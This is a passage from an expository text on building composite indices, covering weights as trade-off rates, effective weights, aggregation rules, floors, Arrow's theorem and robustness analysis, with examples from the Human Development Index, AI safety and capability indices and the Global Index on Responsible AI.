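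The handbook calls weights "essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them. Somebody still has to decide that correlation should determine the weights in principal components, or that a company's own strengths should in benefit of the doubt, even though these methods may look more objective because a computer calculates the numbers.

### Weights as rates of exchange

When builders give testing a weight of 50% and disclosure 20%, most readers will think they mean that testing is more important. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, show that weights in an additive index cannot have this meaning. The index is a weighted sum:

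I = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

The ratio of two weights is the number of points on one indicator that make up for losing one point on the other. If a company loses one point on indicator j and gains s points on indicator r, its total stays the same when −wⱼ + s × wᵣ = 0, or s = wⱼ / wᵣ. If testing has a weight of 50% and disclosure has a weight of 20%, a company can make up for each point it loses on testing by gaining 2.5 points on disclosure.

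A rate of exchange between two indicators depends on their units. If one percentage point of protected species is worth €100 million of income, the weights have to change when income is measured in dollars instead. Importance doesn't depend on units, since someone who thinks that protecting species matters more than national income will think so in either currency.

Normalising the data doesn't remove the problem, because the effective weights then depend on the range of the scores. With min-max scaling and equal weights, one point of governance was worth 3.25 points of disclosure for the three invented companies, but only 65 / 80 = 0.81 points after the fourth company joined. The builders may have chosen equal weights both times because they thought governance and disclosure were equally important, yet the value of a governance point relative to a disclosure point fell by three quarters.

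Munda and Nardo therefore recommend that anyone who adds up scores should ask experts about trade-offs directly. The experts compare two imaginary companies that differ in only two domains, and adjust one score until they consider the companies equally good. For example, they might decide that a loss of 6 points on testing would be offset by 10 more points on governance, or by 15 more on disclosure. That gives three equations:

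- 6 × w(testing) = 10 × w(governance)
- 6 × w(testing) = 15 × w(disclosure)
- w(testing) + w(governance) + w(disclosure) = 1

The resulting weights are 50%, 30% and 20%. An index with n indicators needs n − 1 such comparisons, and the method assumes that the scores are exact. Munda and Nardo admit that this method is much harder than asking what is important. As an alternative, they suggest keeping importance weights but replacing the addition of scores with rules that don't let a strong result offset a weak one.

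Their algebra is correct, and the OECD handbook accepts the conclusion. The problem matters less in practice for checklists of yes-or-no questions. A yes-or-no indicator always has the same range, so its weight is the value of moving from no to yes, which people can judge fairly easily. They may still dislike the trade-offs that equal points imply. In the 2025 transparency index, a company that keeps its model weights secret can make up for it by publishing an organisation chart.

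### How much an indicator really influences the scores

An indicator can have a large nominal weight and hardly affect who comes first. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measure this influence with the correlation ratio, which the statistician Karl Pearson introduced in 1905:

Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y)

Here y is the index score, xᵢ is the score on indicator i, E is an average and V is a variance. If countries are grouped so that each group has about the same life expectancy, the correlation ratio for life expectancy is the variance of the groups' average index scores divided by the variance of all the scores. It runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the variance in the index that would disappear, on average, if life expectancy were fixed. If the relationship is a straight line, the ratio equals the squared correlation between the indicator and the index.

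Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administrative work with equal weights. If the three scores are unrelated but publications have seven times the variance of each of the other two, publications have a correlation ratio of 0.78 and the others should have 0.11 each (the paper prints 0.016 by mistake). The dean can fix this by standardising the scores. But if teaching and administration then correlate at 0.7, their ratios are 0.66 each and the ratio for publications is only 0.23, so publications have about a third of the influence of teaching despite having the same weight.

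In published indices too, an indicator's weight can differ from its influence on the score. The 2009 Human Development Index gave life expectancy and income a weight of 33% each, adult literacy 22% and school enrolment 11%. The correlation ratios, which measure each indicator's influence, were 0.80 for life expectancy, 0.84 for income, 0.78 for literacy and 0.81 for enrolment. Enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence, because all four indicators are strongly correlated. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic".

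In the 2008 university ranking from the Times Higher Education Supplement, the indicators were less closely related and the mismatch had more serious effects. The correlation ratios of related indicators can add up to more than 1, so the last column shows each ratio divided by their sum to make it comparable with the nominal weight.

| Indicator | Nominal weight | Correlation ratio | Share of total |
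|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36.5% |
| Opinion of employers | 10% | 0.54 | 24.3% |
| Teachers per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9.5% |
| Citations per teacher | 20% | 0.38 | 17.1% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5.4% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7.2% |

The number of teachers per student, the ranking's main measure of teaching, had less than half its declared influence. The two opinion surveys together had 61% of the influence instead of the declared 50%.

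Changing the nominal weights often cannot give each indicator its declared influence. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013) calculated the weights that would do so in five indices, and in four of them at least one weight would have to be negative. The exception was the Sustainable Society Index. It weighted the sustainable use of resources and a "sustainable world" at 2/7 each, although their correlation ratios were 0.64 and 0.06. To make them equally influential, the builders would have had to weight them at 16% and 41%.

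A low effective weight is not always a fault. The Future of Life Institute found that none of the nine companies it graded had run human uplift trials, which test how much an AI model helps people to cause harm, on the flagship models it assessed. An indicator that every company fails cannot affect the ranking, so its effective weight, which reflects how much it currently separates the companies, is zero. It still lowers every company's grade, and its nominal weight determines how much the first company to run such trials would gain. If builders raised the nominal weight of every indicator with little influence, they would give the most weight to the indicators on which companies differ least.

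The correlation ratio also does not show the direction of a relationship. In the toy table with equal weights, the correlation between testing and the total is −0.80, so companies that test more tend to have lower totals. Squaring it gives 0.64, which indicates a strong relationship but drops the negative sign. Governance has a third of the nominal weight but a correlation of exactly zero with the total. Index builders should look at the plain correlations as well.

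### Weights that nobody chose

In AI indices, a domain's weight often depends on how many indicators it contains. The 2025 transparency index has 34 upstream indicators, 30 on the model and 36 downstream. Each is worth one point, so the domains weigh 34%, 30% and 36%. The model domain's weight fell by three percentage points when the team rewrote its questions.

The differences in weight are larger within the domains. How a company acquires its data has 12 indicators and a weight of 12%, while accountability, which includes oversight and whistleblower protection, has three. Energy use, carbon emissions and water use get one point each, so together they count as much as accountability. Wan and colleagues explain why they included each topic, but not why data acquisition should count four times as much as accountability. They also report that companies differ most in the upstream domain, so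 its effective weight is probably higher than 34%.

The AI Safety Index instead weights its six domains equally, at 16.7% each, but the domains contain different numbers of indicators. Reviewers choose their own weights within each domain, so the figures below assume that they weight all indicators in a domain equally.

| Domain | Indicators | Weight of each indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | 4 | 4.2% |
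| Existential safety | 4 | 4.2% |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | 4.2% |
| Risk assessment | 6 | 2.8% |
| Current harms | 9 | 1.9% |
| Information sharing | 10 | 1.7% |

Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, so even weighting within each domain would give that subject 12.5% of the index. The four safety benchmarks in the current harms domain would together get 7.4%. Some experts might defend this because employees may notice dangers that benchmarks miss, but the institute doesn't make that argument. When it added indicators on safety incidents and military use to current harms, the even weight of each of the seven existing indicators fell from 2.4% to 1.9%.

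Builders can give equal weight to every indicator or to every domain, but they cannot do both unless each domain has the same number of indicators. Equal domain weights are usually easier to defend, because people can form a view about six broad subjects more easily than about 37 or 100 narrow ones.

### When different weights change the ranking

In the toy table, each of the three companies comes first under some set of weights, so the choice of weights determines which one ranks first. By contrast, at the top of the Summer 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic's published letter grade is at least as high as OpenAI's in all six domains, and OpenAI's is at least as high as Google DeepMind's, so no positive weights on those grades could change the order.

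The letter grades are rounded, though, which hides one known exception. All three companies have a C+ for risk assessment, but the Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI leads that domain. If the institute rounds down, as its figures suggest, OpenAI's lead must be less than 0.4, the gap between a C+ and a B−. Anthropic's overall lead is 0.38, or 2.28 points summed over the six domains. For OpenAI to come first, risk assessment would therefore need a weight of at least 57%, with the other domains sharing the rest equally. Few people would choose such weights, so this objection does not undermine Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

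The domains also agree closely with one another. For five domains, the squared correlation between the domain's letter grades and the overall scores is between 0.88 and 0.96, much as in the Human Development Index. It is lowest, at 0.68, for current harms, which the institute reserves for demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments and processes. Anyone who thinks outcomes are the best evidence of safety might want to give that domain more weight.

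Lower down, the weight of current harms could decide which company ranks higher. Z.ai, in fifth place, has a C− for current harms, worth 1.7, and its other five letters also add up to 1.7. The seventh-placed company, xAI, has an F for current harms and 2.7 for the rest. If current harms has weight w and the other domains share the remainder equally, their scores are:

- Z.ai: 1.7w + 1.7(1 − w) / 5
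- xAI: 2.7(1 − w) / 5

The two are equal when w = 0.2 / 1.9, or about 10.5%. Below that weight, xAI overtakes Z.ai.

This calculation makes the swap look easier than it is. Z.ai's letter grades average 0.57, but its published score is 0.88, so rounding removed about a third of its points. With published scores of 0.88 and 0.65, Z.ai leads xAI by 1.38 points over the six domains combined. Its lead in current harms is less than 2.0, because Z.ai's C− is below 2.0 and xAI's F cannot be below 0. If that lead were 2.0, xAI would be 0.62 points ahead on the other five domains combined, and the companies would swap places only if current harms weighed less than about 6%. If the lead is smaller than 1.38, Z.ai is also ahead on the other five domains, and no weight on current harms would make the companies swap.

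The institute already reports overall scores to two decimal places. If it did the same for domain scores, readers could test their own weights without having to guess the digits lost to rounding.

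## Combining dimensions into one number

In a weighted average, the gain in one domain needed to offset a one-point loss in another is the same for every company. Under other aggregation rules, it depends on the company's current score in each domain. Only some of these other rules let an excellent score hide a terrible one.

### From the average to the minimum

Most common rules belong to one family, the generalised mean, which da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index*, use to compare ways of measuring national wellbeing:

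M = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₙxₙᵖ)^(1/p)

The weights add up to 1, and the builders choose p. If p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which for three equally weighted scores is the cube root of their product. A p of −1 gives the harmonic mean. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

The table applies four of these rules to the three invented companies, with equal weights. The last column gives the lowest score a company could have in one domain and still reach a total of 60.

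| Rule | p | A | B | C | Lowest possible domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 60.0 | 60.0 | 61.7 | 0 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 41.6 | 60.0 | 59.4 | 21.6 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 24.3 | 60.0 | 57.0 | 33.3 |
| Minimum | −∞ | 10.0 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 60 |

Company C comes first under the arithmetic mean, and B comes first under the other three. B takes the lead once p drops below about 0.24, so some rules that penalize low scores less than the geometric mean does would also put B first.

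Suppose A's disclosure score falls from 10 to 9. Under the arithmetic mean, A can make up for this by raising its testing score from 90 to 91. Under the geometric mean, it would have to raise it from 90 to 100, the top of the scale. Under the minimum, no testing score could make up for the loss. B, with 60 everywhere, could offset a one-point loss with a gain of about one point under either mean. The geometric mean therefore makes compensation harder only for companies with uneven scores. It still allows full compensation in percentage terms, since doubling one score cancels out halving another. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues group it with the compensatory rules.

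One study compared 13 methods of combining scores, using ten invented countries, each scored in five domains. The averaging methods, including the geometric mean, produced very similar rankings, with correlations of up to 0.98. Their rankings were less similar to those from methods that emphasised the weakest domain, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.92. The data deliberately included extreme cases, so these figures don't show how often the methods would disagree about real countries.

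One of the invented countries scored 0 in both environmental domains and did fairly well in health, education and income. Another had perfect environmental scores and 0 in everything else. Both got a total of 0 under the geometric mean and the minimum, although they had opposite problems.

A zero often comes from the scaling rather than from a real failure. Min-max scaling gives 0 to the company that comes last in a domain, and each of the three toy companies comes last in one, so both the geometric mean and the minimum would give all three a total of 0.

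*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposed combining ten abilities, including planning, memory and control of a physical body, in a weighted geometric mean to penalise lopsided systems. Any ability at or below a baseline, usually a strong existing system, scores 0. In a plain geometric mean, a system that merely matched the baseline on one ability would therefore score 0 overall, even if it was far ahead on the other nine.

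### The Human Development Index changes its formula

In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched the Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean so that a poor result in one dimension would count against a country even if it did well in the others. Martin Ravallion, an economist then at the World Bank, objected in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* that the new formula put a very low value on longer lives in poor countries.

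Both formulas use the logarithm of income. Under the old one, a country that lost a year of life expectancy could keep its score by raising its income by about 10%, whether it was rich or poor. Under the new one, the extra yearly income per person that makes up for a lost year is approximately:

income × ln(income / 163) / (life expectancy − 20)

The zero points of the 2010 Human Development Index's scales were an income of $163 and a life expectancy of 20. Zimbabwe had an income of $176 per person and a life expectancy of 47, so the extra income needed to offset one lost year of life was 176 × ln(176/163) / 27, or about $0.50. Ravallion's figure was $0.51. Economic growth of 0.3% would have been enough. For Qatar, with an income of about $79,000 and a life expectancy of 76, the same formula gives about $8,800, or 11% of income.

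The geometric mean rewarded countries for improving their weakest dimension, as intended. In Zimbabwe that was income, which was barely above the zero point. But a country's weakest dimension isn't necessarily its most important one. The result also depends heavily on where the builders set the zero point. The programme later lowered it for income to $100, and with the 2010 data that change alone would have raised the value of a year of life in Zimbabwe to about $3.70.

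Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 report, replied in 2011 that the index measures capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be. They said it isn't a measure of welfare for governments to maximise, so its trade-offs shouldn't be read as the price of a life. They are right that nobody should use the index to decide what a hospital is worth, but their reply doesn't fully answer Ravallion. Readers take a rising score as a sign of progress, and Zimbabwe's score could rise while its people died younger. Ravallion also pointed out that a different formula could have limited how far a gain in one dimension makes up for a loss in another, without such extreme trade-offs.

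### Why no set of weights prevents masking

A weighted average can always hide a failure in a critical dimension. Lonkar (2026) gives a short proof in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, using a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1 in which the critical dimension has weight w.

1. System A scores 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on all the others, so its total is 1 − w.
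2. System B scores b on every dimension, so its total is b.
3. If b is above 0 and below 1 − w, A has the higher total although B is better on the critical dimension.
4. Every dimension has a positive weight, so w is below 1 and such a b always exists.

With three equal weights, a company that did no testing but had perfect scores elsewhere would beat one that scored 66 on every dimension. If the builders raised the weight of testing to 90%, it would still beat a company that scored 9 on every dimension.

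Lonkar is concerned with software that reads invoices and bank statements. A misplaced decimal point in a payment matters far more than a misspelled word in a paragraph, but a measure that counts wrong characters gives both errors the same weight. Software can read almost every character correctly and still get the amounts wrong.

The proposition applies to more than averages. Any rule that takes more than one dimension into account can rank a company above another that is better on the critical one. Even the minimum does this, since a company that scores 50 on every dimension ranks above one that scores 90 for testing and 10 for disclosure. The rules differ in what a good overall score guarantees. A minimum of 60 guarantees at least 60 for testing, while a company can have an arithmetic mean of 60 with no testing at all.

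Lonkar concludes that a total may rank systems that have already met the minimum requirements but shouldn't decide which systems meet them. The AI Pluralism Index also has such floors. If the toy index required at least 50 in every domain, only B would qualify. If it required 40, C would qualify too and would come first on its average. The level of the floor can therefore decide the winner, just as the weights can, and Lonkar wants builders to settle both before they see any results.

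### What floors and minimum rules cost

Floors work badly when scores are noisy. Suppose a company deserves 55 in each of six domains, the floor is 50, and every score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The company should pass, but it has a 69% chance of clearing the floor in any one domain and only an 11% chance of clearing it in all six. Another company deserves 90 in five domains and 45 in the sixth. It should fail, but it has a 31% chance of passing, nearly three times the first company's chance.

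A minimum rule has the same weakness, and it also lowers companies' scores as the index adds more measures. With the same errors, a company whose true score is 60 on every measure would get an average minimum of about 52 if the index has three domains, 47 if it has six, and 39 if it uses the lowest of 37 indicators instead.

The OECD handbook mentions leaving out a country's best and worst indicator scores to limit the effect of extreme values. This protects against a freak result, but it also discards the very low score that a floor is supposed to catch. In the toy table, A would keep only its 80 for governance and would rank first. The median has the same problem. The European Commission uses medians in its Resilience Dashboard, and da Silva Vieira and colleagues describe this as highly non-compensatory. A median does limit how much one very high score can make up for low ones, but it also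 limits the effect of one very low score.

It is better to collect more evidence on the critical dimension. Lonkar proposes comparing the floor with the pessimistic end of a confidence interval, so that a system passes only if the evidence shows that it meets the floor. If a system makes no errors in n independent cases, the highest error rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 2,995 cases without an error, and more if the cases resemble one another. This is practical for software that can read thousands of invoices, but not for a company's whistleblowing policy, because the company has only one.

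Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, adds a third verdict, "unresolved", to pass and fail for cases with too little evidence to decide. In an invented example, a law firm will accept defects in at most 3% of the memos that lawyers have reviewed, and it checks 200. With one defective memo, the upper limit for the true defect rate is 2.35%, so the system passes. With two, the upper limit is 3.11%, so the result is unresolved. With 18, the lower limit is 5.9%, so the system fails. The firm also fails the system if any final memo contains a citation that leads to no source, however low the defect rate.

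Floors also give little information about the companies that fail them. If the Future of Life Institute graded each company by its worst domain, Anthropic and OpenAI would tie at D+, Google DeepMind would get a D, and the other six would get an F. Meta's average of 1.32 is four times Mistral's 0.33, but both would get an F. Meta could raise its grade only by improving in existential safety. That might be a good incentive if existential safety is critical, but the grades wouldn't help a customer compare the two companies.

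One compromise is to average the minimum and the arithmetic mean, one of the 13 methods that da Silva Vieira and colleagues include. The toy companies would score 35 for A, 60 for B and about 51 for C. This rule penalises A heavily without reducing its score to its worst result. Publishing the average next to a list of the floors each company failed to meet would preserve more information than any of these formulas.

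### A model that ranks second and often guesses

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of test results. Artificial Analysis (2026) set the current weights in October 2026, when it launched the index's fifth version.

| Category | Tests and weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
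| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% on AA-Omniscience, a test of 3,000 factual questions. This means that on 59% of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

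AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of the index, with 10 percentage points for accuracy and 5 for the hallucination rate subtracted from 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 41% on the second measure, so it gets about 2 of the 5 points available (0.05 × 41). If nothing else changed, it would gain about 3 points by never guessing and lose about 2 by guessing every time. That loss would lower its total from about 62 to about 60, roughly level with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in third place.

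The index penalises guessing. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of the 3,000 questions. It guesses on 600 of the others and gets 150 right. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, which adds half a point to its index score, but its hallucination rate rises from 0 to 33%, which lowers the score by 1.7 points. However, a model can easily make up those points on other tests. A gain of 20 points on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test, offsets a rise of 60 points in the hallucination rate.

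Some of the component tests use much stricter rules, according to Artificial Analysis. In AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks across several business applications, a model gets zero for a task if it breaks a single guardrail, however much work it completes. In FrontierCode 2.0, failing any blocking check also means a zero. But the index averages over tasks and tests, so the penalty stays small. A model that broke a guardrail in one AutomationBench task out of ten, and did the rest perfectly, would lose only half a point from its overall score.

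Compensation is reasonable in an index of general capability, since a model that is better at science and worse at coding may be just as capable overall. It is a poor basis for choosing a model to look up drug doses. A hospital could instead use the component results that Artificial Analysis publishes to drop models above a maximum hallucination rate, then rank the rest. A limit of 50% would exclude GPT-6.2 Astra, whose rate is 59%. The test has enough questions that noise is not a serious problem for this limit. If the model missed 1,200 of them, the margin of error on its rate would be about three points.

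The hospital might instead want a floor that limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, which would select models that are seldom wrong. A limit on the hallucination rate selects models that decline to answer when they would otherwise be wrong, but models with the same rate can still differ in how often they are wrong overall. With a 59% hallucination rate, a model gives wrong answers to 24% of all questions if its accuracy is 60%, but only 12% if its accuracy is 80%.

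### Combining ranks, and Arrow's theorem

Builders who don't trust the sizes of the scores can combine ranks instead. They might award points for each place, or compare the companies in pairs and count the domains in which each scores higher. In the toy table, A beats both B and C on testing and governance, so it wins each comparison by two domains to one. Combining ranks doesn't protect against a weak domain, since A wins with a disclosure score of 10. Some pairwise methods add a veto, which prevents a company with a very low score in any domain from ranking above another.

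Pairwise votes can also produce a cycle. If C's governance score rose to 85 and B's disclosure score rose to 80, A would beat B, B would beat C, and C would beat A, each by two domains to one.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method based only on rankings avoids every problem of this kind. Applied to indices, the theorem covers any rule that combines the rankings from two or more indicators into an overall ranking of three or more companies. Such a rule cannot meet all of these conditions:

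- It always produces a consistent ranking, without circles.
- If every indicator puts one company ahead of another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two companies depends only on how the indicators rank those two.
- No single indicator always decides the result.

Awarding points by rank breaks the third condition. In the toy table, A leads C by 7 points to 6. Suppose two more companies join. Both rank below the original three on testing and governance, but disclose slightly more than A and less than C. First place is now worth five points, and C overtakes A by 12 points to 11.

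The arithmetic mean of scores on a fixed scale escapes Arrow's theorem because it uses the sizes of the scores, not just their order. It avoids circular rankings, preserves unanimous agreement among indicators, compares two companies without regard to others, and gives no indicator a veto. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every composite index is arbitrary. But Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains, even with numerical scores, if points in one domain can't be compared with points in another. An index's builders make that comparison when they choose scales and weights, so the escape depends on a value judgement. Min-max scaling makes the ranking of two companies depend on others again, because newcomers can change the scale.

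Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt applied this reasoning to AI in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), treating tests as voters and models as candidates. They studied seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tests in a benchmark disagreed about which models were best, the more its overall ranking shifted after changes that should not have affected it, such as adding weak models. They observed this pattern in existing benchmarks, and it does not follow from Arrow's theorem, but it is fairly intuitive. If all the tests agree, any method of combining them gives the same ranking, and a single test would have done almost as well. The choice of method matters most when the tests measure different things, and that is also when there is most reason to use several tests.

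Stanford's HELM leaderboard used to rank language models by how often each one beat the others, but its 2025 capabilities edition averages scores instead. Artificial Analysis still uses paired comparisons in AA-Briefcase, where judges compare two models' work on long business projects. The ratings depend partly on which models are included. To keep the index stable, Artificial Analysis freezes each model's rating when the model is added and converts it to a fixed scale, on which 100 rating points equal 0.75 index points. Later models therefore can't change the scores of earlier ones, but two models added months apart may have been rated against different models.

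### Good results that don't add up to a conclusion

People often use an index score as the first step in a longer argument. For example, someone might argue that AI drafts reviewed by lawyers should be reliable because the model does well on legal tests and lawyers catch most errors. Reynolds argues that good evidence for each step doesn't amount to good evidence for the whole argument. This problem differs from masking because the steps can fail to connect even if every score is excellent.

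Sometimes the studies concern different things. In one of Reynolds' examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it is given the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from an application that searches for its own sources. Neither study checks whether the application misses an important case. If it misses one on 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos are defective even though both studies' results are correct.

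The argument can also fail when the studies match perfectly. Suppose a high-scoring system makes errors in 10 of 100 drafts and a low-scoring one in 30 of 100, and that lawyers catch 36 of the 40 errors, or 90%. Someone who combined these figures would expect one error to remain in the high-scoring system's drafts and three in the low-scoring system's. But the high-scoring system's errors may be harder to spot. If the lawyers catch 7 of its 10 errors and 29 of the other system's 30, three of its errors remain and only one of the other's. The order reverses because the 90% average combines catch rates of 70% and about 97%.

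Averages can also hide changes in individual answers. Reynolds cites an experiment that added irrelevant text to test questions in 32 combinations of models and benchmarks. The average score typically changed by 0.7 percentage points, while the score for an individual question typically changed by 6.8 points. The average moved less because gains on some questions largely cancelled out losses on others. A firm that relied on one type of question could therefore see a large drop in quality even though the published average had barely moved.

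A company index can have the same gap between its domains. A company may test its models thoroughly and have an excellent board, yet never show the board the test results before a release. High marks for testing and governance would both be accurate, and any of the aggregation rules would give a high total. Reynolds' remedy is to test the whole process directly, as the law firm does when it checks the final memos. A company index could do this with an indicator for whether bad test results have ever delayed a release.

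## Testing how far a ranking depends on its builders' choices

Changing the weights, the scale or the aggregation rule alone changed which of the three invented companies came first. Testing such choices one at a time can miss combinations that affect the ranking, so a robustness analysis varies them together and records how much the ranks change.

### Recomputing the ranking at random

The standard method has five steps.

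1. List the choices that a competent builder could have made differently, with the alternatives for each. They usually include which indicators to use, how to fill gaps in the data, how to scale and weight the scores, and which rule combines them.
2. Pick one alternative for each choice at random.
3. Recompute every score and rank.
4. Repeat this several thousand times.
5. Report an interval for each company, such as the range that contains 90% of its ranks.

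Suppose the builders of the toy index consider every set of weights equally plausible and can't decide between the arithmetic and the geometric mean. Over many random draws, each company would come first this often:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 49.4% | 5.3% | 45.3% |
| Geometric mean | 27.5% | 25.3% | 47.2% |
| Either, with equal chances | 38.5% | 15.3% | 46.2% |

C comes first most often, but in fewer than half of the draws. Each company also comes last fairly often, so the 90% interval for each one's rank runs from first to third. These scores don't support any particular ranking until somebody decides what the index should measure.

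### Finding the choice that matters most

Sensitivity analysis divides the variation in the results among the choices that caused it. The usual measure is the first-order index:

Sᵢ = V[E(y | xᵢ)] / V(y)

This is the same formula as the correlation ratio used for effective weights, but xᵢ is now one of the builders' choices instead of an indicator. The result y can be a score, a rank, or the average number of places the companies move. The index is the share of the variance in y that would disappear, on average, if the builders settled choice i.

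For example, let y be company A's lead over B, and let the builders choose between two sets of weights and two rules:

| | Equal weights | Weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.0 | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Geometric mean | −18.4 | −4.0 | −11.2 |
| Average | −9.2 | 3.5 | −2.9 |

The four leads have a variance of 110.8. The average leads under the two rules have a variance of 69.8, so the rule's first-order index is 69.8 / 110.8 = 0.63. The same calculation gives 0.36 for the weights. The builders should therefore spend more time on the aggregation rule than on the weights.

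The remaining 1% comes from an interaction, meaning that the effect of the weights depends slightly on the rule. Interactions can be much larger. A choice's total-effect index is its first-order index plus its interactions with other choices. A large gap between the two indices suggests that testing choices one at a time would be misleading.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scored 135 countries on how they govern AI, with human rights as the standard. Researchers in each country looked for public evidence from November 2023 to September 2025. They assessed 376 policy frameworks, such as laws and national strategies, along with 828 government initiatives and 615 initiatives by civil society organisations.

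The index has 38 indicators, and 37 of them belong to three pillars:

- AI Policy (60%) covers government frameworks and initiatives on 17 subjects, from children's rights to public procurement.
- CSO Engagement (10%) covers the part that civil society organisations play.
- Enabling Conditions (30%) uses 15 indicators from existing datasets, including the World Bank's Rule of Law score and the share of electricity from low-carbon sources.

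The last indicator is a penalty for governments that use AI in unacceptable ways, such as social scoring. One documented case lowers a country's total by 4%, and four or more lower it by 10%.

The weights go back to the first edition, when the core team divided 100 points among its pillars. Adeleke and colleagues kept the same logic for the new structure. They gave civil society only 10%, partly because its influence on policy is indirect and the data are harder to compare across countries.

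A statistical audit of the index used an adapted version of the COIN tool, which the Joint Research Centre developed for checking composite indices. Adeleke and colleagues call the audit independent but do not name the auditor, and one of them, Daniela Benavente, co-wrote the tool's user guide. By contrast, the Joint Research Centre itself analyses the country ranking in WIPO's *Global Innovation Index 2025* (2025) and adds confidence intervals to the ranks.

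The audit tested a fixed set of 47 versions instead of thousands of random draws. Forty-two of them covered every combination of seven ways of scaling the data, three sets of weights (official, equal and random) and two ways of averaging the pillars. The other five used only ranks or pairwise comparisons.

The published intervals cover far fewer versions, only the 15 that combine a linear scale with an arithmetic mean. They also leave out each country's best and worst rank among those 15.

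| Country | Official rank | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1 | 1–1 |
| United States | 27 | 21–33 |
| China | 42 | 40–72 |
| Ukraine | 44 | 26–49 |
| North Macedonia | 58 | 31–62 |
| South Africa | 77 | 48–79 |
| Mexico | 81 | 63–85 |
| Belarus | 111 | 102–131 |
| South Sudan | 135 | 135–135 |

The top and bottom of the ranking are very stable. But even in this restricted set, about a third of the countries have intervals that span more than ten places, and in the middle third of the ranking about half do. Adeleke and colleagues say the problem affects "a few countries", which understates it.

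Many of the intervals are lopsided. South Africa could rise 29 places but fall only two, while China could fall 30 but rise only two. The likely cause is equal weighting, which raises civil society's share from 10% to 33% and cuts AI Policy's from 60% to 33%. For example, a country scoring 50 for policy, 10 for civil society and 40 for enabling conditions would lead one scoring 30, 60 and 50 by 43 to 39 under the official weights, but trail it by 33 to 47 under equal weights. The countries that could fall furthest include China, Belarus, Pakistan and Qatar, which fits this explanation, although the methodology doesn't give each country's rank under each set of weights.

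Using a geometric mean changed the ranking more than any other choice, especially with equal weights. Tests that vary one choice at a time miss this kind of interaction. The ranking changed this much even though the audit used a mild version of the geometric mean, which adds 50 to every pillar score before averaging and subtracts 50 afterwards. With equal weights, a country with pillar scores of 60, 0 and 60 gets 40 from the arithmetic mean, 0 from an ordinary geometric mean and about 35 from the mild version. Adeleke and colleagues don't report how far individual countries moved under the mild version.

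Missing data had less effect overall but a large effect on a few places. Palestine lacked eight of the 15 enabling conditions, and Antigua and Barbuda lacked five. Both moved by ten or more ranks when the audit recomputed the ranking without estimates for the missing values. Leaving a value missing effectively replaces it with the average of the country's other indicators in the same pillar and dimension.

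### Whether the sensitivity is a weakness

Adeleke and colleagues write that the sensitivity "should not be perceived as a weakness of the index". They argue that it shows the need for better data on civil society, which would let them raise that pillar's weight in future editions. They also consider it important that a country's strengths can offset its gaps while AI governance is so new.

They are partly right. If the three pillars measure different things, the ranking should depend on how much weight each one gets. If changing the weights never changed the ranking, the pillars would largely repeat one another. Giving less weight to poor data is also sensible.

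However, giving a pillar a low weight because its data are poor means that the total no longer reflects how important each pillar is. Readers who see South Africa in 77th place will not guess that it might rank much higher if civil society were easier to measure. If the team raises the civil society weight once the data improve, South Africa could climb many places without changing how it governs AI. This sensitivity is a weakness in the ranking, even if it is not a fault in the evidence, because the official rank is more precise than the evidence supports.

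Adeleke and colleagues leave geometric means out of the intervals because, they say, linear, arithmetic versions are more consistent with the methods they adopted. This reason is also weak, since a robustness analysis is supposed to show what happens under methods the builders did not adopt. They have a better argument, which is that the survey data contain many zeros, and a zero can pull down a geometric mean even when it only means that researchers found no public evidence. That would justify reporting the geometric results separately with a warning, but not omitting them.

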